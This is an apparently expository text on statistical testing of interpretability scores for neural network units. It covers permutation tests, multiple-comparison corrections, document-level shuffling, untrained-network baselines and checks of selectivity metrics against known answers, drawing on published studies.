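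The test needs both same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. An autoencoder with random activations gets a nearly perfect specificity score, because the autoencoders in the study typically had about 24,600 features and two random choices would almost never coincide. It would do terribly on same-meaning pairs, whose top features should match.

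This affects two of the findings. Specificity rose from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 onward, and it was higher for attention output than for MLP output. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers and attention help distinguish meanings. But the attention features also had a lower F1, so they probably changed more often when the meaning stayed the same. The top attention features may simply change more easily from one sentence to the next. The finding about depth is more plausible, since the lexical contribution ratio also falls in deeper layers, but specificity alone can't establish it.

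Minegishi and colleagues also found that, for words with different meanings, the vectors of sparse autoencoder features were further apart than the model's original activations. Sparse vectors often have few active entries in common, so they might be far apart even when the meaning is the same. It would be more useful to measure how much further apart they are when the meaning differs than when it stays the same.

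### What holds up

The layer-level comparison doesn't depend on the SSI, the probes or the ablations. It shows that a shared word is enough to make a layer's activations similar, even when the meanings have little in common. Similar activations for two senses of a word are therefore weak evidence that a neuron has compressed two concepts. The claim that form matters more than meaning is less secure, because the synonyms are imperfect and, in left-to-right models, some clues to a word's meaning come too late to affect its activations.

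The held-out experiment is evidence that some single neurons in GPT-2 help to distinguish senses. It is uncertain how common they are and what share of form detectors truly ignore meaning. A more reliable test of a particular "bank" neuron would use at least 31 sentences per sense, with the clue before the word, and add sentences with synonyms and unrelated words. A neuron that detects the word form should respond about equally to both senses of "bank" and hardly at all to "lender" or "riverside".

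## Testing a score against chance

A unit can look selective by chance, even if its responses don't depend on class. Suppose a unit fires at random on 10% of images, with a response of 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, and we test it on 1,000 classes of 50 images each. It fires for five images per class on average, but the number varies by chance, and the class with the most usually has about 13. The unit's mean response is then 0.26 for that class and about 0.10 for the others, which gives a class selectivity index of (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.26 + 0.10), or about 0.44.

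An index of 0.44 is therefore ordinary for this unit, and about 7% of such units would reach 0.50 or more. These values come from the null distribution, which is the distribution of a statistic's scores when the effect it is meant to detect is absent. The null distribution depends on the unit and the dataset, so no single cutoff for the index suits every case. If the unit fires on only 1% of images, the class with the most hits usually has four, against an average of 0.5, and the index is about 0.78. If it fires on 10% but each class has 500 images, the index falls to about 0.19.

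*Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (You, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) includes an early attempt to correct for this. It studies networks that predict how far away each point in a photograph is. The paper divides distance into 64 ranges and applies the class selectivity index to each unit's average response per range. The baseline assumes that the 64 averages are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The numbers below the highest one are then, on average, half as large as the highest, so the expected index is (1 − ½)/(1 + ½) = 1/3. The units in the two main networks averaged 0.43 and 0.47 on test images, which the paper takes as evidence of some selectivity for depth.

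That conclusion depends on the assumed distribution. If the 64 averages followed an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the baseline would be about 0.65 and both networks would score below it. If each average came from thousands of unrelated responses, all 64 would be nearly equal and the baseline would be close to 0. Computing the baseline from the unit's own responses avoids having to assume a distribution.

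The same problem arises when a researcher searches for the best unit for a category. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) scored single dimensions of language models' hidden states by how well their sign separated 50 tokens for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. For a binary response like this, their score equals the AUC. The best dimension for each concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average. When they repeated the search with 100 random sets of 50 tokens, the 95th percentile of the best dimension's score was 0.63 to 0.65. Picking the best of a few thousand dimensions with random signs would give about the same result. The real concepts score far above this level, but a researcher who compared the best dimension with the usual chance value of 0.5 would also find "detectors" for random sets of tokens.

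### The permutation test

A permutation test builds the null distribution from the data by breaking the link between responses and labels:

1. Compute the statistic with the real labels, including any selection step, such as finding the class with the highest mean.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs. Leave the unit's responses unchanged and keep the same number of inputs in each class.
3. Compute the statistic again, repeating every selection step.
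4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

The 1 stands for the real labelling, which is one more arrangement if the labels don't matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that this formula keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. Shuffling the labels leaves the responses unchanged, so the test allows for a unit that is often silent or has a few extreme values.

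Suppose a unit's responses to three dog images are all higher than its responses to three cat images. Its AUC is 1, but with only six images this is weak evidence of selectivity. There are 20 ways to choose which three images carry the label "dog", and one of them gives this result, so the exact p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. More shuffles also make the estimated p-value less variable. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 shuffles and about 0.002 with 10,000.

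Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the random unit's top class is "teapot", with 13 hits. If we shuffle the labels and count only the hits for "teapot", we get 13 or more in about 1 in 1,000 shuffles, so the unit looks like a significant teapot detector. If we instead find the class with the most hits after each shuffle, that class has 13 or more about 63% of the time, so the correct p-value is about 0.63, not 0.001.

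*The Granularity Axis* (2026) shows how the strength of the evidence can depend on what a shuffle test holds fixed. The paper looks for a direction in a language model's activation space that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles sorted into five levels. One test kept the direction fixed and shuffled only the labels, and it gave strong evidence that the levels lie in order along the direction. Other tests also rebuilt the direction from the shuffled labels each time, and they gave weaker evidence. All the tests used 20,000 shuffles, so the number of shuffles doesn't explain the difference.

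The shuffle also has to remove the effect being tested. The random rotations that Gupta and Kumar used on image embeddings do not, because they leave every distance between images unchanged.

### Testing thousands of units

If 10,000 units have no preference and we test each at a threshold of 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance. Researchers demonstrated this problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found locations in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

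The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 10,000 units, each needs an uncorrected p-value of 0.000005 to reach a corrected value of 0.05, which requires at least 199,999 shuffles.

A max-statistic correction needs far fewer shuffles. The researcher applies the same shuffle to all units at once, records only the highest score among them, and repeats this 1,000 times. A real score that exceeds 95% of the 1,000 recorded maxima is significant at 0.05 after correcting for all 10,000 units. Using the same shuffle for every unit preserves the correlations between units, so two nearly identical units don't count as separate chances for a false positive.

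The units' scores need to be comparable for this to work well. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the maximum raw difference in mean activation. Dividing by the standard deviation made the scores larger under random labels than under real ones, because noise dominated the standard deviation. But with raw differences, features with large activations tend to set the maximum, so a feature with small activations may fail the test even if it separates the categories perfectly. AUC doesn't depend on scale, so it is a good choice when all the units are tested on the same inputs.

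Both corrections limit the probability of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary if the aim is a list of units for further study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives on the list. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 units have a p-value of 0.005 or less. Chance would produce about 50 such units, or 5% of the 1,000, so the procedure accepts all of them at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

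When many effects are real, this correction removes few significant results. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compared sets of neurons linked to a concept with random sets of the same size, for 72 labels. Without correction, 43 labels were significant at 0.05, and the correction removed only one, whose p-value rose from 0.035 to 0.058. However, the comparison used only five random sets per label. The permutation formula cannot give a p-value below 1/6 with so few, so the researchers used a test that assumes normally distributed scores. Five values are too few to check this assumption reliably.

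### Shuffling text by document

An ordinary permutation test assumes that any label was equally likely to be paired with any input. This assumption fails for tokens in running text, because a unit's responses to tokens from the same document are usually similar.

Suppose we test whether a unit prefers financial text, using 100 documents of 500 tokens each, half of them financial. If the unit's responses within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the 50,000 tokens carry only as much information as

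$$\frac{50{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.1} \approx 980$$

independent tokens. A test that shuffles labels token by token will overstate the evidence. Among units with no preference for financial text, about 78% would be significant at 0.05 and about 64% at 0.001. Using longer documents would make this worse.

The solution is to shuffle labels between whole documents, so that each document keeps all of its tokens and responses and only the label "financial" moves. The number of documents, not the number of tokens, then determines how strong the evidence can be.

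When labels change within a document, such as whether a token is inside a quotation, a researcher can pair the responses from one document with the sequence of labels from another document of the same length. This keeps each quotation in one piece and each label at its original position. A similar method, the circular shift, uses a single document. It moves every label along by the same number of places, and labels that pass the end wrap around to the start. For example, a shift of two places turns 0011100 into 0000111. The shift needs to be large enough that a response isn't paired with the label of a nearby token. Because shifting changes the position of each label, it may create a false effect if the unit responds to position.

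In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) measured how many false detections result from ignoring this problem in calcium imaging. This method records brain cells through a fluorescent signal that fades slowly after a cell is active, so the signal at one moment is similar to the signal just before it. The animal's behaviour is also similar from one moment to the next. The researchers simulated 500 cells and 20 behavioural variables, with each cell linked to exactly one variable, so 5% of the 10,000 pairs were related. Tests that treated every moment as independent used a threshold of 0.001, yet only 6–13% of the pairs they detected were real, compared with 5% for pairs picked at random.

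INTENSE replaces these tests with circular shifts, which preserve the slow changes in both signals. It first screens all pairs with a small number of shifts and keeps 2–8% of them. In simulations with strong signals and reliable responses, about 60% of the pairs it kept were real. After a full test with many more shifts, 99% of the remaining pairs were real for continuous variables such as speed, and 92% for variables with distinct states such as resting.

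Pospelov and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from 16 mice. To estimate the rate of false discoveries, they ran the same procedure on recordings in which they had destroyed the alignment between brain activity and behaviour. Only 2–3% of the accepted pairs were likely to be false. Interpretability researchers could check their own procedure by pairing a language model's activations with labels from the wrong documents and counting the units that still pass.

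Shuffling can't rule out a confound. A mouse runs more in some parts of an arena than in others, so a cell that responds to running will also have a real statistical association with location. When Pospelov and colleagues accounted for such overlaps, the number of cells selective for several variables fell from 1,480 to 868. Much of the reduction came from rules they had set in advance about which of two related variables to keep, so the exact number depends on those rules. Similarly, in text, a unit that responds to French words will pass a test for French context.

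### The grandmother-cell scores

In their search for grandmother cells in TabPFN, Knauer and Rodner calculated the null distribution with a formula instead of shuffling. A neuron's surprisal for a concept is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the fraction of neurons with at least as much mutual information about it, and its selectivity is that surprisal as a share of its total over all $C$ concepts. If no neuron prefers any concept, a neuron's rank for each concept is random, so $q$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The surprisal then follows an exponential distribution, and the selectivity follows a beta distribution with

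$$P(\text{selectivity} \geq x) = (1-x)^{C-1}.$$

Half of all neurons would have a selectivity of 0.5 or more for a given concept by chance if there were two concepts, but only about two in a million would if there were 20.

Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of two p-values, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, and multiply it by $2NC$ to correct for running two tests on every pairing of $N$ neurons and $C$ concepts. Surprisal can never be significant after this correction. Its smallest possible p-value is $1/N$, for the neuron that ranks first, and multiplying that by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively determines the result.

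They report one neuron for each of four tasks that involve predicting what will happen to emergency patients. The concepts are diagnoses.

| Prediction task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
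| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The last neuron has the highest possible surprisal, log 2,304, because it ranks first among all 2,304 neurons for transport accidents. But every concept has a top-ranked neuron, even in a network with random weights. A high surprisal shows that a neuron is unusual compared with the rest of the network, but its association with the concept may still be weak.

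The selectivity needed for significance depends heavily on the number of concepts. The values in this table follow from the formula for a network with 2,304 neurons.

| Number of concepts | Average selectivity by chance | Selectivity needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.06 |

A selectivity of 0.5 would be insignificant with 20 concepts but overwhelming evidence against chance with 100. The formula also assumes that concepts are unrelated and that neurons are independent, but diagnoses overlap and neurons in the same layer often respond alike. Knauer and Rodner list these assumptions as a limitation.

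A later tool drops these assumptions. In *ConceptTracer* (2026), Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner replace surprisal with saliency, which is the normalised mutual information $I_{ij}$ between neuron $i$ and concept $j$, from 0 to 1. Selectivity is still a share of the total:

$$\text{saliency}_{ij} = I_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{I_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} I_{ic}}.$$

Saliency measures the strength of an association directly, so it doesn't depend on how a neuron ranks among the others. To test both scores, ConceptTracer shuffles the pairing between patients' diagnoses and activations. It keeps each patient's diagnoses together, so a patient with cardiogenic shock still has the broader diagnosis of shock. Shuffling each diagnosis separately would create patients with impossible combinations. The tool then applies a max-statistic correction to each score and a Bonferroni correction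 for combining the two scores.

In a newer version of TabPFN, less than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. The number of concepts still affected the selectivity values. The significant neurons formed two clusters, with higher selectivity for the 24 broad diagnoses and lower selectivity for the 282 intermediate and 354 specific ones. A neuron equally informative about every concept would score 0.04 on a list of 24 and 0.003 on a list of 354, so the clusters don't show that TabPFN represents broad diagnoses more cleanly.

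The best neurons in this study responded to conditions such as cancer, heart disease and depression, and none responded to transport accidents or congenital malformations. The two studies used different scores, model versions and lists of concepts, and Knauer and colleagues also left out diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases. Strongly selective neurons were rare in TabPFN in both studies, but they responded to different concepts.

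### Significance and size

A statistically significant score can still be tiny. With 10,000 inputs in each of two groups, a Cohen's d of about 0.04 is enough for a p-value below 0.01. That corresponds to an AUC of 0.51, so the score separates the groups barely better than chance. Language model datasets often contain millions of tokens, so almost any difference will be significant.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how large the gap between statistical significance and importance can be. They gave five Pythia models sequences to copy, made of tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common. They called an MLP neuron selective if its average activation differed between bands (analysis of variance, p < 0.01). By this definition, 62–68% of neurons were selective.

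Only about 1% of neurons would pass by chance, so most of these differences are probably real. But the percentage doesn't show how large they are. With 1,000 inputs per band, a neuron would pass even if the band explained just 0.3% of the variance in its response. Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured the neurons before the nonlinearity, which may remove some of the differences before they affect later layers.

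Their other experiments suggest that the bands make little difference to how the models copy. They inserted the internal state from one prompt into another and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. The four larger models did so 96–99% of the time on average, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The experiment replaced the state of a whole layer, so it doesn't rule out a role for particular neurons, but it gives no reason to think that two thirds of the neurons are specialised for token frequency.

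One solution is to set separate thresholds for significance and effect size. Pospelov and colleagues accept a pair only if its p-value is below 0.001 and its mutual information is at least 0.04 bits. The effect size threshold is partly arbitrary, so a researcher should fix it in advance and report the full distribution of scores.

A score far above chance can still be misleading, because a permutation test can rule out chance but can't show that the statistic was a good choice. AlexNet has about 720 correctly classified images per class. If a unit fired at random on 20% of these images, with equal strength each time, its selectivity index would be only about 0.11. The many AlexNet neurons with an index above 0.9 would easily pass a permutation test, yet their index is a misleading measure of how well they separate classes.

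### Comparing with an untrained network

A unit can pass a permutation test even in an untrained network, because random weights also turn different inputs into different activations. For example, a unit in an untrained image network may respond more to snow scenes than to others because snow is bright, and a permutation test would correctly find this difference significant. To find out whether a score depends on training, researchers compute the same score in a network with the same architecture but random weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null".

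Some popular measures fail to distinguish trained networks from networks with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the AUC scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random versions.

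A further control helps explain why. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, drawn anew each time the token occurred, the scores fell to nearly chance. In the models with random weights, each token still had a consistent embedding, which the random layers passed on in altered form. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a single word, and "the word 'bank'" is an easy explanation to write and check.

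Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference. They separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, not that they find nothing meaningful.

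Comparing a trained network with random ones can also change how probe results are interpreted. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on each layer of BERT to predict whether film reviews were positive, and repeated this with 100 randomly initialised copies. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A random network keeps enough information about the words for a probe to learn which ones are typical of a positive review or are usually nouns. A layer that doesn't do significantly better than the random copies still contains the information, but that isn't evidence that BERT computed it.

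Which weights to randomise depends on the question. In a third experiment, probes on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters predicted the locations of places from their names, and the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did better than the random ones, most clearly in the final layers. This comparison measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, but measuring the effect of training as a whole would require randomising the embeddings too.

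A score can be the same in trained and untrained networks even when training has taught the network something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make, so the probe's score did not reflect what the network had learned.

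Researchers can also randomise the analysis method while leaving the network trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. When probes could use five features, these frozen versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to a harder test, which uses a few features to control how a model completes sentences about who gave something to whom. In that test, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. A random baseline that nearly matches the trained method on one measure may therefore do much worse on another.

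To test a single neuron's score against chance, we can rotate the layer's activations at random and score the new coordinates as if they were neurons. The rotation works for this purpose because it preserves the information in the layer and changes only the directions along which we read it, though it is useless for testing clusters.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a higher real score suggests |
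|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Responses, class sizes | The response is related to the label |
| Labels shuffled by document | Also the structure within each document | The same, for running text |
| Randomly rotated activations | The information in the layer | Neurons are more selective than arbitrary directions |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Architecture, embeddings | Training the layers increased selectivity |
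| Random weights throughout | Architecture, tokenizer | Training increased selectivity |

Neuron 17 in a trained network has no natural counterpart in a separately initialised one, so the comparison has to be between whole distributions of scores. Suppose the 99th percentile of units' AUCs for dogs is 0.95 in a trained network and between 0.70 and 0.75 in each of 20 untrained networks. The trained network's value is higher than all 20, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Adding more units from the same untrained network wouldn't lower the p-value, because they all come from a single random initialisation. Repeating the comparison with a second selectivity score is also useful, since Lado and Dobs found that face-selectivity metrics agree less in untrained networks than in trained ones.

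## Testing a score against known answers

A label that is too broad or too narrow can still score far above chance. To check whether a statistic can detect this, researchers apply it to cases where they already know the answer. They can corrupt a label they know to be correct, build data with effects of known size, or simulate units whose behaviour they have chosen.

### Removing and adding labels

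Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two such tests and applied them to their 18 metrics. Both start with a unit and a concept that describes it well, such as an output unit trained to recognise beagles and the label "beagle".

The missing-labels test removes each correct label with probability one half, so about half of the beagle images are no longer labeled as beagles. This simulates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds a label to random images where it is wrong, until twice as many images have it. This simulates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

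In both tests, the new labels describe the unit less well, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled the metrics to a range from 0 to 1 and ignored any fall of 0.001 or less. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units.

The table shows the results for an ideal unit, which is active for exactly the 100 images out of 10,000 that show its concept. Precision and recall have their usual definitions.

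| | Correct labels | Half removed | As many wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, labelled | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Active, unlabelled | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Silent, labelled | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Silent, unlabelled | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

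Precision stays at 1 when the label is too broad, because it depends only on the images that activate the unit, and the wrongly labelled images don't activate it. Recall stays at 1 when the label is too narrow, because it depends only on the labelled images, which all activate the unit. F1 combines the two and falls in both tests, as does the correlation between the unit's activation and the label.

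The class selectivity index was not among the 18 metrics, but it does badly here. It hardly changes when half of the labels are removed, and it doesn't change at all when half of the labels are wrong. Cohen's d does poorly with narrow labels. For example, if a noisy unit has a d of 2 for a concept found in 1% of inputs, removing half of the labels lowers d only to about 1.97.

### Which metrics passed

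Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on image and language models in eight settings. Most units had a known function, such as the output units of image classifiers and GPT-2. The correct concept for a hidden channel is unknown, so they used the class label that best matched each channel's strongest responses. The percentages show how often the score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

| Metric | Half of the labels removed | Wrong labels added | Result |
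|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Average precision | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in means | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
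| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Fail |

A fifth metric, a version of average precision in which the label predicts whether the unit is active, also passed. Ordinary average precision, in which the unit's activation predicts the label, passed on real units but failed for an ideal unit whose concept occurs in almost half of the inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labelled with that concept means nearly every input is labelled, so any ranking scores close to 1.

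The balanced accuracy in the table is the average of recall and the share of other inputs that don't activate the unit. It equals (informedness + 1)/2, so maximum informedness, the measure Martin recommended, also can't show that a label for a rare concept is too narrow.

Real categories do not grow or shrink at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests using WordNet, replacing each concept with its smallest broader category or its largest subcategory. Some percentages changed, but the same five metrics passed.

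These failures matter for polysemantic and context-dependent units. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the label "cat" is too narrow, and AUC or recall alone may not reveal the problem. If a unit responds to "bank" only in financial articles, the label "bank" is too broad, but the label's precision is still 100% because every input that activates the unit contains the word.

### Why rare concepts cause trouble

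Most of the failures occur when the concept is rare. Suppose an ideal unit's concept occurs in a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs. After half of the labels are gone, a fraction $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ of the unlabelled inputs still activate the unit. Each of them ties with every labelled input, and a tie costs half a point, so AUC falls by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}.$$

This is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of inputs and 0.00025 for a concept in 0.1% of inputs. Accuracy falls by $\gamma/2$, which also approaches zero as $\gamma$ shrinks, while F1 always falls by one third.

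Real units show the same pattern. In two settings with bird photographs, where every concept occurred in at least 5% of the images, AUC fell for all units when half of the labels were removed. In an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, AUC fell for only 21% of the output units.

The 21% depends on the minimum fall of 0.001, and rises to 78% with a minimum of 0.0001. AUC usually moves in the right direction, but by too little to notice.

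AUC still measures what it is meant to measure. If a unit responds to all birds, sparrows activate it more than almost everything else does, so an AUC near 1 for sparrows is correct, but it doesn't show that the unit detects sparrows specifically.

Insensitivity to missing labels can even be useful. Some researchers generate images of a concept and treat every image in an existing dataset as a negative example, although some of those also show the concept. These labeling errors hardly affect AUC, but the researchers then also need a metric that can detect when a description is too narrow.

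The choice of inputs can also make a good metric fail. Several studies of language models calculated correlation from a sample in which half of the inputs were those that activated a unit most strongly and half were random. Oikarinen and colleagues reproduced this sampling with 25 inputs of each kind, and correlation then fell for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test. If the wrong labels affect 1% of inputs, a random sample of 25 includes no affected inputs about 78% of the time. Weighting the inputs to correct for the uneven sampling solves this problem.

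### Finding the correct description

Another test is whether a metric can pick out the correct description from many wrong ones. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known functions, scored every pairing of a unit and a description with the metric, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

Across the tested settings, correlation scored an average of 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 0.81, AUC 0.76 and precision 0.67. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, scored only 0.09 because most inputs neither activate a given unit nor show its concept, and their arbitrary order determines most of the ranking.

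The test is much harder when the descriptions include broad categories, and a metric can score well simply because the test lacks such plausible wrong answers. Precision scored 0.999 when the only options were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but 0.08 after Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each. A beagle unit has perfect precision for "beagle", "dog" and "animal", so precision can't distinguish between them. Correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94.

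Cosine similarity has the separate flaw of changing when a constant is added to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of bird-concept units, cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04. Correlation didn't change, because it subtracts the mean first. Later layers can easily compensate for a constant shift, so correlation is the safer choice.

Most units in this ranking test were output units or units trained to match a concept, and hidden units may behave differently. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the two label tests as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes them could still be misleading for other reasons.

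### Judging a unit beyond its top activations

Most studies that ask people to rate a description show them only the inputs that activate the unit most. This measures precision, so it can't reveal that a description is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used the correlation across all inputs. This is expensive, because labelling 50,000 images for one description of one unit costs about $600.

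Rater errors are a second difficulty. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that false positives can outnumber true ones when a concept is rare. The estimated error rate for raters in the 2026 version is about 23%. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept and one person rates each image, raters would correctly mark about 38 images as showing it and wrongly mark about 11,500. A unit that responded to exactly the 50 images that show the concept would have a correlation of only 0.04 with these ratings.

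The researchers cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. They used an image-text model called SigLIP to guess which images show the concept, sampled more of the images expected to contribute most to the correlation, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

To reduce the effect of errors, they used the ratings to estimate the probability that each image shows the concept. If the concept is expected in 5% of images and three people rate each one, the probability is about 66% when all three say yes and about 15% when only two do. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases.

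A check of the whole procedure against known answers used ten channels from a ResNet-50 and images with ImageNet labels. In a simulation with the same rate of error, random sampling with majority votes needed about 40 times as many ratings as the procedure to reach the same accuracy.

They then scored 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions for $2,160. The best of the five description methods had an average correlation of only about 0.2, so its descriptions explained roughly 4% of the variance in a unit's activation. Rating errors are unlikely to fully explain this low correlation, because the same method scored only 0.24 in one network and 0.30 in the other when SigLIP supplied the labels instead of people, even though the method had also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions.

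The winning method was the only one designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations. Two methods that used language models to describe units did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the images that activate a unit most, which makes their descriptions too specific. It is unclear from the low scores whether better descriptions exist, because many units may respond to things that no short phrase can describe.

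### An artificial language with known effects

To test whether a method correctly separates the effects of word and context, a researcher needs data in which the size of each effect is known, which labelled images don't provide. Houghton and colleagues built their artificial language for this purpose.

Each example in the language combines one of 60 word forms, one of four grammatical classes and one of 400 contexts. Every form occurs 24 times in every class, each time in a different context. The probabilities of the next token are

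$$\text{softmax}\big(s\,[\,w_F F + w_C C + w_I I + w_X X\,]\big),$$

where $F$, $C$ and $X$ are the effects of form, class and context, and $I$ is the interaction between form and class. The constant $s$ controls how unequal the probabilities are. By changing the weights $w$, Houghton and colleagues could make any effect stronger or weaker, or switch off all but the context.

They trained small networks on these languages in 37,800 runs and split the hidden-layer activations into form, class and interaction effects. A larger effect in the language generally produced a larger measured effect, but the proportions didn't match. The measured interaction was larger in wider ReLU networks and smaller when context had a stronger influence on the language.

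The mismatch may have arisen because the networks learned the effects in different proportions from those in the language, or because the measurement is wrong. To rule out the second explanation, Houghton and colleagues built activation vectors directly from components of known size instead of taking them from networks. They added noise and applied the same measurement to 252,000 such datasets.

The table shows results for vectors with at least 768 dimensions and 24 examples of each form in each class. Each share is the interaction as a fraction of the total for form, class and interaction, which excludes context.

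| True interaction share | Median measured share | Interaction detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 5% |
| 0.100 | 0.101 | 100% |
| 0.333 | 0.340 | 100% |
| 0.667 | 0.670 | 100% |

The measurement is therefore accurate under these conditions. Even with noise, when the variation between contexts was 50 times as large as the variation between words and classes, the median measured share was 0.10 for a true share of 0.10. The measurement also rarely shows an interaction where none exists, which supports the earlier finding that ReLU networks develop a small interaction even when the language has none.

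The validation covers whole layers, not single units. Much of the noise averages out in a vector with hundreds of dimensions, but a single unit has only one. The narrowest vectors in the test had eight, and there the method falsely detected a class effect in 14% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. Anyone applying the method to single units should repeat the validation on them.

Natural text poses another problem, because an apparent interaction between word and class could come from the preceding words. In English, the noun "walk" often follows "the" and the verb often follows "to", whereas in the artificial language context is independent of form and class.

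To test this, Houghton and colleagues predicted each word's hidden state from the one at the preceding position. They fitted the predictor to other words, so it could only learn how context carries over in general. It explained 8% to 21% of the interaction in the final layer, and a more flexible predictor gave nearly the same result. They conclude that most of the interaction comes from how the network processes the word itself. But both predictors used only the preceding position, so they could have missed information that attention brought directly from earlier words.

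### A test with planted units

A similar check for single units doesn't require training a network. The following procedure is a suggestion, not a published method, and its figures come from calculations rather than experiments.

1. Take a collection of real text. Record the token at each position and whether the document is financial.
2. Create the token, context and conjunction units from the earlier example, which respond to every "bank", to every word in financial documents, and only to "bank" in financial documents. Each of these responses is 4, and all others are 0.
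3. Add noise to the responses. It stands for everything else in the text that might affect a real unit. A realistic source is the recorded activations of a real neuron, swapped between documents of equal length so that they no longer match the text.
4. Calculate the chosen statistic and classify each unit by a rule fixed in advance. Repeat this many times with new noise, and count how often the rule mistakes one type for another.
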